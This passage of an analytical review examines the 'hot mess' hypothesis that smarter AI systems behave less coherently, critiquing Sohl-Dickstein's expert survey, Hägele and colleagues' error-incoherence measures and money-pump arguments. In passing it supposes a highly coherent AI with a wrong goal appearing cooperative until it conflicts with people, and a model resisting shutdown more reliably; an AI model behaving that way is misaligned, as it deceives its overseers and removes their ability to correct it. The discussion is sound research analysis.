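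If the trustees wait for the coin to land, one of them will veto the trade either way. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each has an equal chance of a large gain or a small loss, so both should prefer to agree. But they will then trade jewelry for keepsakes as though they had an exchange rate between the two, much like Yudkowsky's hospital administrator. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore have a reason to fill some of them.

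The "trammelling concern" is Petersen's name for the worry that this process would eventually fill all the gaps. He and Eric Chen answer it with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five meters away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will get there. This doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could equally well have set off toward the water.

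That answer assumes the agent had considered its options in advance. For agents that face options they had never thought of, Petersen proved limits on how far the gaps in their preferences can close. No gaps close unless new options appear, and even then the number of options that the agent can't rank against each other permanently limits how many can close. Some sets of options therefore remain unranked however many choices the agent makes.

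A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen had redefined trammelling, and that his proposal makes all of it happen at the start. The complaint is reasonable, because the trustees settle on an exchange rate before the dealer arrives and then stick to it, so the dealer sees much the same behavior as from a single owner with complete preferences. But they settled only the trades they expected. If someone offers them a painting that one likes and the other doesn't, they may again be unable to agree.

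### Losses too small to matter

Even if every inconsistent agent risked a loss, preventing that loss might not be worth the trouble. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails. Shah allows that an agent might leave a flaw in place because fixing it isn't worth the effort, but adds that if the agent were superintelligent, humans would then be unable to find any flaw they could exploit.

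Suppose the purchasing agent that keeps returning parts and buying them again does this once a month, for a $5 fee each time. The company that owns it loses $60 a year, so retraining the agent for $10,000 isn't worthwhile. But if the company runs 10,000 copies, it loses $600,000 a year, and retraining pays for itself in about six days. The company could also forbid the agent to buy back anything it has returned, which would stop the losses without changing its preferences. The pressure toward coherence therefore depends on how often the flaw causes a loss and on whether the cheapest remedy changes the agent's preferences.

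Supporters reply that an agent can lose something without meeting a swindler. Wentworth and Lorell complain that critics imagine a literal money pump and then object that nobody will try one on them. They argue that an agent constantly faces choices, and their robot example shows that those choices can fail to serve any final goal even when no one else is around. This is a good answer to the claim that exploiters are rare, but it doesn't show that ordinary inconsistencies do much harm. An agent that takes a slightly longer route on Tuesdays is choosing inconsistently, but it may lose only a few seconds.

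In *Are there other better theories of rational agents?*, a 2025 discussion, one participant asked what observation would count against von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework itself, rather than just show that a particular agent violates its axioms. The reply was that the theory has correctly predicted some parts of the economy, though it gets others wrong. That record can justify using the theory as a guess about AI, but the guess still has to be tested against evidence about AI.

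The arguments do support the claim that if a system already has goals beyond its next action, and its inconsistencies set those goals back enough, then the system or its makers have a reason to remove them. AI Impacts similarly concluded that agents that are already somewhat goal-directed face some pressure toward coherence. Neither the axioms nor the money pumps determine how strong that pressure is. To measure it, researchers have to compare the choices of weaker and stronger systems. They have to design the comparison carefully, because a model that picks the egg half the time and the album half the time could be indifferent or could have a preferential gap, and they can't tell which until they add the dollar to one option.

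## The hot mess hypothesis and the reasons given for it

Sohl-Dickstein complained that many ideas about AI risk have only long written arguments behind them, so he looked for an assumption he could test. He chose the assumption that superintelligent machines will be supercoherent, and proposed the opposite: "The more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." He then asked colleagues to rank animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. He based his hypothesis on his observations of people and language models, and on a general point about complex systems.

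### People and language models

People seem to be the smartest animals, yet they often act against their own goals. This may be partly because a more complicated mind has more desires that can conflict. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish not to want it, while a simpler animal probably has no wishes about its own desires.

Sohl-Dickstein added that, even among humans, it isn't clear that smarter people are more coherent. The evidence is mixed. *Who Is (More) Rational?* describes a large field experiment that tested whether people's choices fit any utility function. People with more education and higher incomes were more consistent. Education and income are only rough signs of intelligence, but the result counts against him. But the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that, among university students, many tests of rational thinking have a surprisingly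 weak connection to cognitive ability. Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favor of what one already believes, is almost independent of intelligence. Students probably vary less in ability than the public does, which would weaken any connection. Neither finding shows that smarter people are less coherent, as the hypothesis would predict if it held within our species.

His other example was that language models' misbehavior depends on phrasing and the random seed. This reasonably described the chatbots of 2023, but it covers only one level of capability. The hypothesis is about a trend, so to support it we would need to see that more capable models are more erratic than less capable ones.

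### Why complexity might make coherence harder

Sohl-Dickstein also argued that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Requiring everything a system does to serve a single goal is a very strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as the system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex.

Counting possible behaviors shows why this is plausible. A thermostat distinguishes two situations, too cold and warm enough, and can turn the heating on or off. There are four ways to assign an action to each situation, and one of them keeps the room comfortable. For a robot that distinguishes ten situations and has four possible actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. If only one action serves the robot's goal in each situation, only one of those ways serves it in all ten.

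The count assumes a goal fixed in advance. As Shah showed, every policy maximizes some utility function, so the constraint rules out policies only if it specifies a particular goal or limits goals to those simple enough to recognize.

The complexity argument also assumes that a system has to get each situation right separately. A navigation app uses a map and a method for finding the shortest route instead of storing an answer for every pair of addresses, so adding a thousand streets doesn't make it less consistent. A mind that relied on one general method could likewise grow without becoming messier, while a mind made up of thousands of separate habits would have more ways to contradict itself with each new one. The argument therefore depends on how much of a system's ability comes from separate habits.

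Greater ability also gives a system more ways to look incoherent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* compared a person who runs the heater with the window open to a thermostat that does the same. The person seems to be defeating their own purpose because they could close the window, which the thermostat can't do. Someone in the same discussion suggested that a system with many goals and many ways of reaching them is harder to predict than a simple one, even if it is more goal-directed.

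### Language models as dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues (2026) restated the argument in terms of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum or the weather. When a language model writes, its state includes the text so far, and each new token moves it to a new state. A response is a path through the space of possible states, which is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token continuations.

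An optimizer is a system whose path leads toward lower values of some fixed score, called a loss. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is a simple example. Many dynamical systems do nothing of the sort. A planet that orbits its star keeps returning to where it was, so its motion can't be steadily lowering any score that depends on its position. (A preference cycle rules out a utility function for the same reason.)

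Hägele and colleagues conclude that a language model has to learn to act as an optimizer, just as it has to learn to do what people intend, and that nobody knows which will prove more robust. They expect optimization to become harder as models gain abilities, because the space of states and actions expands. In a summary of the research, they went further and claimed that the number of constraints needed for steady progress toward a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They gave no proof there, but such growth could come from the number of regions in the space. If we divide each dimension into ten parts, three dimensions give a thousand regions and ten dimensions give ten billion. A system that needed a separate constraint in each region would be hopeless to train. The navigation app avoids this problem because it uses one method for all the regions.

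### How deviations build up along a path

Hägele and colleagues also argue that variance, the part of a system's error that changes from run to run, usually builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it.

Someone trying to follow a straight line in the dark might stray about a centimeter to the left or right at random with each step. Some of the deviations cancel out, so the walker will typically be about 10 centimeters from the line after 100 steps and about a meter from it after 10,000. If the walker had a flashlight and halved the distance to the line before each step, they would typically stay within a centimeter or two of it, however long the walk.

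Averaging many answers to the same question is one way to correct errors, but an agent that acts in the world often can't go back and try again. An agent that emails a customer the wrong price can't unsend the message, but it can send another with the right price. A system that keeps comparing its situation with its goal can recover from many mistakes that it can't undo, and this ability is part of what makes an agent capable.

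Accumulation also doesn't explain why long tasks should produce mostly random failures. Suppose the walker in the dark also drifts a millimeter to the left with every step. This drift is bias, the part of the error that is the same on every run, and it never cancels out. After 100 steps it adds up to 10 centimeters, about the same as the random deviation. After 10,000 steps it is 10 meters, while the random deviation is still only about a meter. In this simple picture, bias matters more as tasks get longer.

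Variance dominates only if small early differences send the later steps in different directions, as when a model's opening lines commit it to one approach. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more variable as models reasoned for longer, but they presented the dynamical-systems argument as motivation and didn't test the mechanism.

### What "measure zero" means

Hägele and colleagues also wrote that systems that optimize a fixed loss are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems." A perfectly thin line across a dartboard has measure zero in the same sense. It contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it. A skilled player who aims at the line can still land very close to it.

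A dot moving around a screen shows how this applies to optimizers. Let x be its distance to the right of the center and y its distance above the center, and suppose that

rightward speed = −x + b × y

upward speed = c × x − y.

The −x and −y terms pull the dot toward the center, and the other terms can bend its path. The dot takes the steepest route down some fixed surface only if b and c are exactly equal, which has probability zero if we pick them at random between −1 and 1. But for almost every such pick, the dot still gets closer to the center at every moment.

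The measure-zero claim is therefore true of perfect optimizers but can be false of systems that only make steady progress, and steady progress might be all a dangerous agent needs. The rule in this example already includes a pull toward the center, but a language model has to acquire one through training.

### The objection that grammar is measure zero too

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* dismisses the claim as vacuous and relies on a quoted answer from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to refute it. The answer points out that systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are also measure zero. If rarity were a reason to expect failure, we should expect language models to write gibberish. But developers run a directed search for useful behavior rather than picking a model at random from all possible systems, so the rarity of a property is little evidence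 about whether training will produce it. The critique adds that AI companies are already putting considerable effort into building systems that can solve hard problems reliably over long periods.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the objection and replied that it was his point. He said that almost every interesting property of a dynamical system is measure zero, and that developers usually have to work hard to get each one. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of the outcomes their developers train them to achieve. He wants to know whether, when they still fail, they will steadily pursue the wrong outcome or pursue no consistent outcome.

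The claim in this reply is narrower than the original hypothesis, which was about an agent's behavior as a whole. A model could become more coherent overall while its few remaining failures became more random.

The measure-zero argument is a good reason not to assume that coherence comes automatically with intelligence. But it can't show that coherence is harder to train than grammar, which language models have learned very well. We also can't use it to predict what failures will look like, because that requires knowing whether models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue any goal steadily. Both properties are rare, so their rarity doesn't indicate which comes first. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure the order directly by training small models to imitate an optimizer.

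Sohl-Dickstein also argued that AI companies are working to reduce their systems' total error, with no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. But pressure on the total can change the division. Suppose a model's total error is 10, with 9 from variance and 1 from squared bias. To halve the total, the developers would have to reduce the variance to 5 or less, even if they eliminated the bias. If failures on valuable tasks became mostly random, companies would have a strong commercial reason to reduce that randomness.

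### Why a fixed training loss need not give a fixed goal

Developers often train a model to minimize a single loss, but Sohl-Dickstein gave several reasons why this need not give the model a single goal.

One reason given for the hypothesis is that people use models in settings unlike the ones they were trained in. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. When a shopkeeper asks it to manage the electricity bill, there is no text to predict correctly, and it isn't clear that the model's behavior minimizes anything in particular.

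In reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions and receives rewards, even the training objective usually shifts. Developers often train the model on records of what earlier versions of it did, and those versions may have had different weaknesses. Many methods also train two models together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how well they will turn out. The actor learns from these estimates, but the critic has to revise them as the actor improves, which changes what the actor is learning to do. Sohl-Dickstein compared this process to a dynamical system that isn't descending any fixed surface and so could, in principle, go around in circles.

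He also doubted Omohundro's claim that evolution is one of the forces that remove irrational behavior. A peacock with a larger tail may have more offspring than its rivals even if large tails make the species worse off. Selection of this kind doesn't steadily improve any single score.

These points show that a fixed loss doesn't guarantee a fixed goal, but training might still produce one. Stale data and a changing critic make learning less direct, but the reward may still be the same for every version of the actor, for example if it depends on whether a program passes its tests. Training also doesn't guarantee the goal that the developers wanted, so a model may end up with no stable goal or with a stable goal that nobody intended.

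### Rising coherence as a warning sign

Sohl-Dickstein allowed that a sufficiently intelligent entity might reverse the trend by making itself more coherent. He suggested that people may already do something like this when they form organizations with a mission.

A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that a superintelligent AI would find it easier than people do to make itself more coherent. Hormones constantly adjust human motivation, and evolution has left us with minds that are hard to alter. The commenter thought an engineered system, even a messy one, should be at least slightly easier to change, and a superintelligent one would be more capable of making the changes. This resembles Omohundro's argument about self-repair, so the two sides disagree more about the current trend than about what a very advanced system could do to itself.

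Sohl-Dickstein proposed watching whether intelligence and coherence begin to rise together. If they do, he wrote, we should worry that AI systems may develop the more frightening kind of misalignment. He thought incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, but a highly coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with what people wanted.

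It is hard to choose what to measure. Companies want agents that can stay on task for days, and success would make those agents both more capable and more coherent, in the sense of persisting in their goals. Ordinary commercial progress would therefore set off the alarm. Developers would also have to check what a model was becoming more consistent about, because the alarm would go off whether the model was following instructions more reliably or resisting shutdown more reliably.

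## What expert rankings of intelligence and coherence show

When Sohl-Dickstein tested his hypothesis in 2023, he had no single measure of coherence that applied to a crow, a company and a chatbot, so he asked people for their opinions. He defended this by noting that the usual argument about AI risk also relies on words like "intelligent" and "coherent", which have no agreed definitions. He called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive.

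### How the survey worked

Four people listed 60 entities between them. One listed well-known machine learning models of varied capability, another non-human organisms, a third well-known people, and the fourth institutions such as companies, governments and charities. Five raters sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six other raters sorted them by coherence. One of the intelligence raters had also listed the organisms, so 14 people filled the 15 roles. Hägele and colleagues, who reported the survey again in 2026, give the number of people as 15.

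The intelligence raters judged each entity's capability, regardless of how well the entity used it. The coherence raters received a longer prompt. They judged how well the entity's behavior could be explained as an attempt to optimize a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". These were meant to be three ways of putting the same question. The raters had to judge machine learning models by their behavior in use, not during training.

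To reduce bias, Sohl-Dickstein kept his hypothesis from the participants and let them choose the entities. Each rater saw the list in a different random order and ranked only one of the two qualities, so nobody could adjust one ranking to suit the other. The participants were all people he knew who had a PhD or were studying for one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning.

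The list of people included some fictional characters, which he had planned to analyze separately. Their ranks were too noisy to interpret. Some raters placed them among real humans, while others put them beside organizations or gave them the lowest possible intelligence.

### Smarter entities ranked as less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's rank across the raters and plotted intelligence against coherence separately for living creatures (including humans), organizations and machine learning models. In each plot, the more intelligent one set of raters judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other set tended to judge it.

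All three plots rely on the same 11 raters, so they aren't independent confirmations. If the coherence raters all tended to judge simple things as coherent, that would have affected every plot.

When he put all the entities on one graph, the downward trend remained within each group, but the groups were offset from one another. At the same estimated intelligence, the raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures. He suggested that evolution might explain the gap, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. Something similar might hold for institutions. If so, researchers could check whether longer-lasting institutions are more coherent than others of equal intelligence.

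He also warned that rankings across such different groups are hard to interpret. At least one rater put every organization above every individual human, because organizations consist of humans and the rater had no other way to compare them. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reported from the raw data that only two of the five intelligence raters ranked GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, above an oak tree.

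The gap between machines and living creatures may have a simpler explanation than evolution if the commenter is right. If the raters ranked the models too low on intelligence, each model would appear next to much simpler creatures, such as trees and insects, which rank high on coherence. The models would then look unusually incoherent for their intelligence even if they followed the same trend as living creatures.

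The same commenter thought that the results for humans alone did little to support the hypothesis. Sohl-Dickstein had written that the trend held for humans too, but he did not plot the human results separately. The list of people was poorly suited to testing this, because the person who compiled it was uncomfortable naming anyone widely seen as unusually stupid and so included only people of about average intelligence or above.

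### Raters disagreed about coherence

The intelligence raters produced similar rankings, even for entities of different kinds, but the coherence raters often disagreed sharply. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the trend was larger than the standard errors, which estimate how much an average might change with a different set of similar raters. But he accepted that the disagreement should make us suspicious of what the coherence rankings measured.

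An average rank can look fairly precise even when the raters disagree widely. Suppose six raters rank a bank 10th, 20th, 30th, 40th, 50th and 60th for coherence. Its average rank is 35, with a standard error of about 8. If instead three raters interpret the prompt one way and rank the bank 10th, while the other three interpret it another way and rank it 50th, the average is 30, with a standard error of about 9, even though no rater ranked the bank near 30th.

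Random disagreement is unlikely to have created the trend, because noise usually weakens the relationship between two rankings. A misunderstanding shared by all six raters is a more serious problem, because the standard errors reflect only differences between raters and wouldn't show it.

The raters may have mistaken behavior they didn't understand for behavior without a purpose, a possibility Sohl-Dickstein raised himself. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but get a lower coherence ranking because it is smarter and people understand fewer of its actions.

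One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested another explanation, that intelligent things live in more varied environments, which makes their behavior more varied and therefore seem less coherent. Another replied that ants live almost everywhere while sloths live in a few kinds of forest, and that thermostats operate on space probes beyond Pluto. This second commenter thought the range of an entity's behavior mattered more than the range of its surroundings. A human and an amoeba can live in the same place, but the human can do many more things there.

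A third participant doubted that a single ant is coherent, because an ant that follows a misplaced scent trail can end up walking in circles, defeating its own purposes. A rater who didn't know this would probably picture an ant steadily gathering food.

### One prompt, at least two questions

The coherence raters may also have disagreed because the prompt asked about different things. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that the prompt combined at least two notions of coherence. An entity can be coherent because one fixed goal explains everything it does, or because its actions don't undermine one another.

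Raters may rank the same entity differently depending on whether they take coherence to mean having a single simple goal or not undermining oneself. For example, a town library lends books, runs a homework club and gives people somewhere warm to sit in winter. A rater looking for a single simple goal, like a thermostat's, would rank the library low because no such goal explains all of these activities. A rater looking for self-sabotage would rank it high because the activities don't interfere with each other, and the homework club may bring in new borrowers. The rankings would be reversed for a man who joins a gym every January and quits every March, because he has one simple goal, getting fit, but keeps undermining it.

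Taken literally, the phrase "single fixed utility function" wouldn't count against the library, because a utility function can give weight to books, homework and warmth together, provided that the library trades them off at steady rates. Shah goes further and argues that some utility function fits any behavior, which would tie all 60 entities for first place. The raters must have had something less formal in mind, probably a single obvious purpose.

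Omohundro and Yudkowsky predicted that capable agents would stop defeating their own aims, not that they would have only a few aims. If the raters gave intelligent entities lower coherence scores for having many goals, the survey shows only that smarter entities tend to do more kinds of things. It would count against the prediction only if it showed that they also defeat their own aims more often.

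Another commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* agreed with most of the rankings and thought they described something real: how well an entity coordinates its own parts. On this view, Google can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is probably less coherent. The commenter also gave the example of a student who learns a textbook's theorems well enough to solve its exercises but doesn't see how they connect to the rest of mathematics. The student is better at mathematics than before, but their knowledge is less integrated.

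In these cases, capability plausibly rises while coordination falls. But the student isn't working against any goal, and the new theorems may become useful once the student connects them to older knowledge. A survey that groups this student with the man who keeps quitting the gym can't show which kind of incoherence increases with intelligence.

### How the choice of entities could create the pattern

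The choice of organizations poses another problem, because people tend to list the ones they have heard of. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that both intelligence and coherence help an organization become well known. Choosing well-known organizations can therefore make the two qualities look negatively correlated even if they are unrelated.

Suppose there are 400 companies, with 100 of each of these kinds:

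- intelligent and coherent
- intelligent and incoherent
- unintelligent and coherent
- unintelligent and incoherent.

Intelligence and coherence are unrelated among these companies, because half of the intelligent ones are coherent and so are half of the unintelligent ones. Suppose that the 100 companies with neither quality never become famous. Among the remaining 300, half of the intelligent companies are coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones are, so a survey of famous companies would show a negative correlation between intelligence and coherence.

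Statisticians call this collider bias. The commenter didn't think it explained the results for plants and animals, and instead blamed raters for treating "coherent" as "easy to describe". But the bias could affect more than the organizations, because Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known people and well-known machine learning models. A model can become well known for being unusually capable or for doing one job very reliably, and a model with neither advantage is unlikely to be listed.

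### Measured consistency in people

Researchers have measured how consistently people choose without relying on anyone's impression. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red account. A computer randomly set a new exchange rate for each decision.

The consistency test compares a person's decisions. Suppose that in one round they can have up to 100 blue tokens, up to 50 red ones, or a mixture in which each red token replaces two blue. They choose 20 blue and 40 red. They could have had 40 blue and 20 red with room for more tokens, so they seem to prefer the mixture they chose. In another round the limits are reversed, and each blue token replaces two red. They choose 40 blue and 20 red, although they could have had 20 blue and 40 red with room for more. If this person always prefers more tokens to fewer, no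 utility function fits both decisions. Someone who always preferred red, or always split the tokens evenly, would pass.

Participants who were younger, male, better educated or better paid were more consistent in this experiment. *Who Is (More) Rational?* also reports that households had 15 to 19 percent more wealth for each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between people) in the participant's consistency. The relationship held among people with similar incomes and education, and barely changed when the researchers also accounted for past income, tolerance of risk and personality. This suggests that the token task measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people rich.

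The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* examines cognitive ability itself rather than education. Some researchers had thought that people of higher ability were more willing to take risks, perhaps because they were more confident about judging the odds. The meta-analysis instead attributes the apparent connection to decision errors, which people of lower ability make more often.

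Errors can look like a taste for risk. Suppose a test offers ten choices between a safe payment and a gamble, and eight of the gambles are worth less on average than the safe payment. A careful person who neither likes nor dislikes risk takes two gambles. Someone who answers at random takes about five and appears to like risk, even though random answers show no preference.

Both sources suggest that abler people choose more consistently, which counts against the hot mess hypothesis as a claim about people. But they measure preference coherence on small, tidy tasks that are the same for everyone. The survey asked about an entity's behavior as a whole, and more capable people may take on harder and more varied projects. A successful executive could divide the tokens perfectly and still have abandoned two novels and strained a marriage by working long hours. The laboratory results therefore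 don't refute the raters' impressions, though they are better evidence about consistency in the economists' sense.

### From coherence ranks to "error-incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, presented the survey in 2026 alongside their experiments on language models. They collected no new rankings. They reversed the old coherence ranks, so that the entities raters had judged least coherent ranked highest, and labeled the result "error-incoherence".

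Elsewhere in their work, error-incoherence means the share of a model's error that changes from run to run. Calculating it requires a correct answer and several attempts at the same task. The 2023 prompt mentioned neither, and it is hard to say what a correct answer would be for an oak tree or a government. Error-incoherence can also differ from a rater's judgment of a machine. Suppose a model tells the shopkeeper, in exactly the same words every time, to both raise and lower all prices. Its errors don't vary, so its error-incoherence is 0, but a rater could reasonably call it a hot mess.

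The new label has some basis in the original essay, where Sohl-Dickstein restated his hypothesis in a footnote as a prediction that variance would outweigh bias in a superintelligent AI's behavior. But that was his interpretation of the hypothesis, and the raters weren't asked to judge it.

The relabeling makes the 2026 evidence look more unified than it is. Hägele and colleagues cite the rankings together with two model experiments to support the claim that larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent. The experiments measure how errors vary, while the survey records what six people thought about coherence in general. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls it "unserious" to report the survey as a separate line of evidence. That is harsh, since the survey's design and small number of participants are described openly, but the raters didn't rank how much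 errors vary, so their rankings can't confirm a result about it. Anthropic is more careful in its own summary, where it writes that smarter entities are "subjectively judged" to behave less coherently. It also calls the raters experts, which is fair when they rate machine learning models but less so when they rate governments and sea anemones.

### Better versions of the survey

To improve the study, Sohl-Dickstein proposed clearer definitions, more raters from more varied backgrounds, and a larger set of entities chosen more systematically. He also suggested preregistration, which means recording the hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data, so that researchers can't pick whichever test gives the most striking result.

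His most useful proposal was to vary the definition of coherence. One group of raters could judge only whether a single goal explains an entity's behavior, and another only whether the entity undermines itself. If smarter entities scored lower with the first group but not the second, the original result would mostly reflect how many goals they have. If they scored lower with both, the hot mess hypothesis would have much better support.

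He also wanted to replace the sorting task with simple comparisons, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. Ranks depend on what else is on the list. A mouse and a human might be next to each other on a short list but 20 places apart on a longer one. Sixty entities make 1,770 possible pairs, but each rater could answer as few as they liked and stick to subjects they knew about.

The answers could then be used to give each entity an Elo score, as in chess. The difference between two scores predicts how often one entity will win a comparison. On the usual chess scale, if an ostrich scored 200 points higher than an ant, about 76 percent of raters would judge the ostrich smarter. The method assumes that the entities can be ranked on a single scale. If most raters found a bank more coherent than a crow, the crow more coherent than a chatbot, and the chatbot more coherent than the bank,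 no set of scores could match their answers.

He thought it would be even better to replace opinions with measurements. Intelligence already has rough proxies, including parameter count or training compute for models, IQ for humans, and encephalization quotient (brain size relative to that expected for body size) for other animals. Coherence is harder to measure, but for models working on one kind of task, he suggested checking whether performance holds up when researchers make small changes to the instructions or the random seed used in training.

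For living things and organizations, he proposed measuring what share of a limiting resource, such as food, water, money or staff time, goes to activities that don't directly serve their purpose. A charity that spends 30 percent of its staff time on work unrelated to its mission would have an incoherence of 0.3. He acknowledged that some decisions about what counts would be awkward, such as whether fundraising serves a charity's mission or whether play helps a young animal survive.

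The method also requires researchers to decide the purpose in advance. He suggested survival and reproduction as the purpose of living things. By that standard, a violinist with no children would count as highly incoherent even if she practiced six hours every day.

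## How to measure coherence across weaker and stronger systems

Sohl-Dickstein hoped to replace opinions about coherence with measurements. A more capable system may be more coherent on one measure and less coherent on another, and even a good measure can mislead if researchers test the weaker and stronger systems under different conditions.

### Five properties called coherence

| Property | What researchers record | What counts as perfect | What it misses |
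|---|---|---|---|
| Preference coherence | Choices between many pairs of options | All the choices fit one stable ranking, with no preference cycles | Whether the system acts on its ranking |
| Consistency of failures | Results of the same task over many runs | Every failure is the same | How often the system fails |
| Consistency within a transcript | Statements, decisions and errors in a single run | Later steps agree with earlier ones | Whether another run would go the same way |
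| Goal persistence | How long the system keeps working after setbacks and distractions | It continues until it reaches the goal | Whether it is pursuing the goal or stuck in a loop |
| Internal coordination | Work that one part of the system undoes or wastes | No rearrangement of the same parts would achieve more | How much the parts can achieve |

Suppose the shopkeeper has an AI agent that orders bread. When the shopkeeper asks which of two bakeries it prefers, its answers always fit the same ranking, so its preference coherence is perfect. But it miscounts the loaves by a different amount in each weekly order, so its failures vary from run to run. Within a single run, it may use the same wrong count in the order, the invoice and the shelf plan. It may also keep working on the order through a day of interruptions, while a second copy of the agent cancels whatever it buys.

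Hägele and colleagues studied only how failures differ between runs. After critics objected to the name "incoherence", a member of the team replied in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team member also listed two other notions that matter for alignment: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one transcript are closely related. The researchers now write "error-incoherence" in the paper, and in their revised summary they say they care mainly about what errors look like rather than how often they occur.

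Internal coordination is the hardest of the five to measure, because researchers have to estimate what the same parts could have achieved together. The commenter who thought Google had become less coherent as it grew proposed calling internal coordination "relative coherence" and the ability to put many things together "absolute coherence". Absolute coherence can increase while relative coherence falls.

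### Choosing what to compare

A comparison should specify whether it measures a model alone or a model together with the software around it. Suppose one laboratory tests a model's single answers, while another tests the same model inside software that averages eight answers. Averaging leaves the bias unchanged but divides the variance by eight. If the single answers have a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 8, variance makes up 89 percent of their error. After averaging, it makes up only 50 percent. Anyone who took both results to be about the model alone would think it had become more coherent.

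Researchers also need to decide whether to use a measure that requires a target answer. Error-incoherence requires one, unlike measures based on choices between pairs of options. When Hägele and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of safety questions, they had no target to measure bias against, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and reported only how much those lists varied. A weak model that repeats one stock refusal would score as very consistent. A stronger model that gave six different sensible answers would vary more, but calling that variation "error" would assume that only one of the answers was right.

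A comparison of weaker and stronger systems can give opposite results depending on whether the tasks stay fixed or get harder. Suppose a small model's error-incoherence is 0.4 on tasks that take a person ten minutes, and a larger model's is 0.3 on the same tasks. If people then use the larger model for day-long projects, where its error-incoherence is 0.6, the errors they encounter in practice become less systematic, even though the larger model's errors are more systematic on the original tasks.

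Sohl-Dickstein combined the two kinds of comparison to defend his team's conclusions. He argued that greater intelligence doesn't consistently reduce error-incoherence on fixed tasks and that longer tasks reliably increase it, so smarter models doing more complex work should make more incoherent errors. His prediction is about models as people will use them, so it could come true even if every new model were more consistent than the last on every existing test. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought harder tasks would obviously produce more mistakes, but saw no reason for consistent misalignment to increase as tasks get harder. Someone replied that it would be more surprising if the share of error due to variance increased with model size.

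The ranking of systems from weaker to stronger also depends on how capability is measured. A model with 30 billion parameters ranks below one with 70 billion by size. But training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so the smaller model ranks higher by compute if it learned from ten times as much text. It might also score higher on benchmarks but have a shorter time horizon. A commenter in the same discussion imagined a system that outperforms most people at most tasks but can't break a new problem down into problems it has already solved. Such a system would have excellent benchmark scores but an "abysmal" time horizon.

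If a system with high benchmark scores but a short time horizon also wandered off task, it would be evidence of falling coherence on a graph against benchmark scores but would look normal on a graph against time horizon. Time horizon is an especially awkward axis for goal persistence because a system can't finish long tasks without persisting at them, so a positive relationship between the two is partly built in.

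### How scores can mislead

Error-incoherence can rise simply because a system gets better. Suppose one coding agent passes an automatic check of its program in 60 percent of runs, and a better agent passes it in 90 percent. For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, and measure the squared distance from a perfect result. The calculation for one check is:

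| | Weaker agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Squared bias | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Variance ÷ total error | 0.6 | 0.9 |

On a single check of this kind, the ratio equals the pass rate as long as the agent sometimes fails, so an agent that passes more often scores as more incoherent. Over a whole benchmark, the ratio can rise or fall as the agent improves. It falls if the improvement removes the occasional failures and leaves only the checks that the agent fails every time.

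Comparing systems at matched accuracy makes the ratio easier to interpret. Suppose two agents each pass half their checks. One passes the same five out of ten in every run and fails the others, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each of the ten in half of its runs and scores 0.5. The agents fail differently, and accuracy can't explain the difference because it is the same for both. Hägele and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they split each model's attempts at the same question into longer and shorter ones, because the two groups had similar average accuracy.

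Answer-position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. A weak model might always choose whichever option comes first. If a researcher lists every pair of vacation spots alphabetically, this model prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo and Athens to Cairo. Its choices fit a single ranking perfectly, although it has no preferences about travel. Asking about every pair in both orders reveals the position bias, because the model reverses all its choices. On a multiple-choice test, the same model would give the same wrong letter in every run, and shuffling the options would turn this apparent bias into variance.

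Ratios also don't show how large the errors are. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1, the highest possible. A much worse model, with a variance of 0.3 and a squared bias of 0.3, scores only 0.5 even though its variance is 300 times as large. The ratio indicates whether a model's few remaining failures would be alike, but judging how much erratic behavior there is also requires the variance and the bias themselves.

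### When a perfect player randomizes

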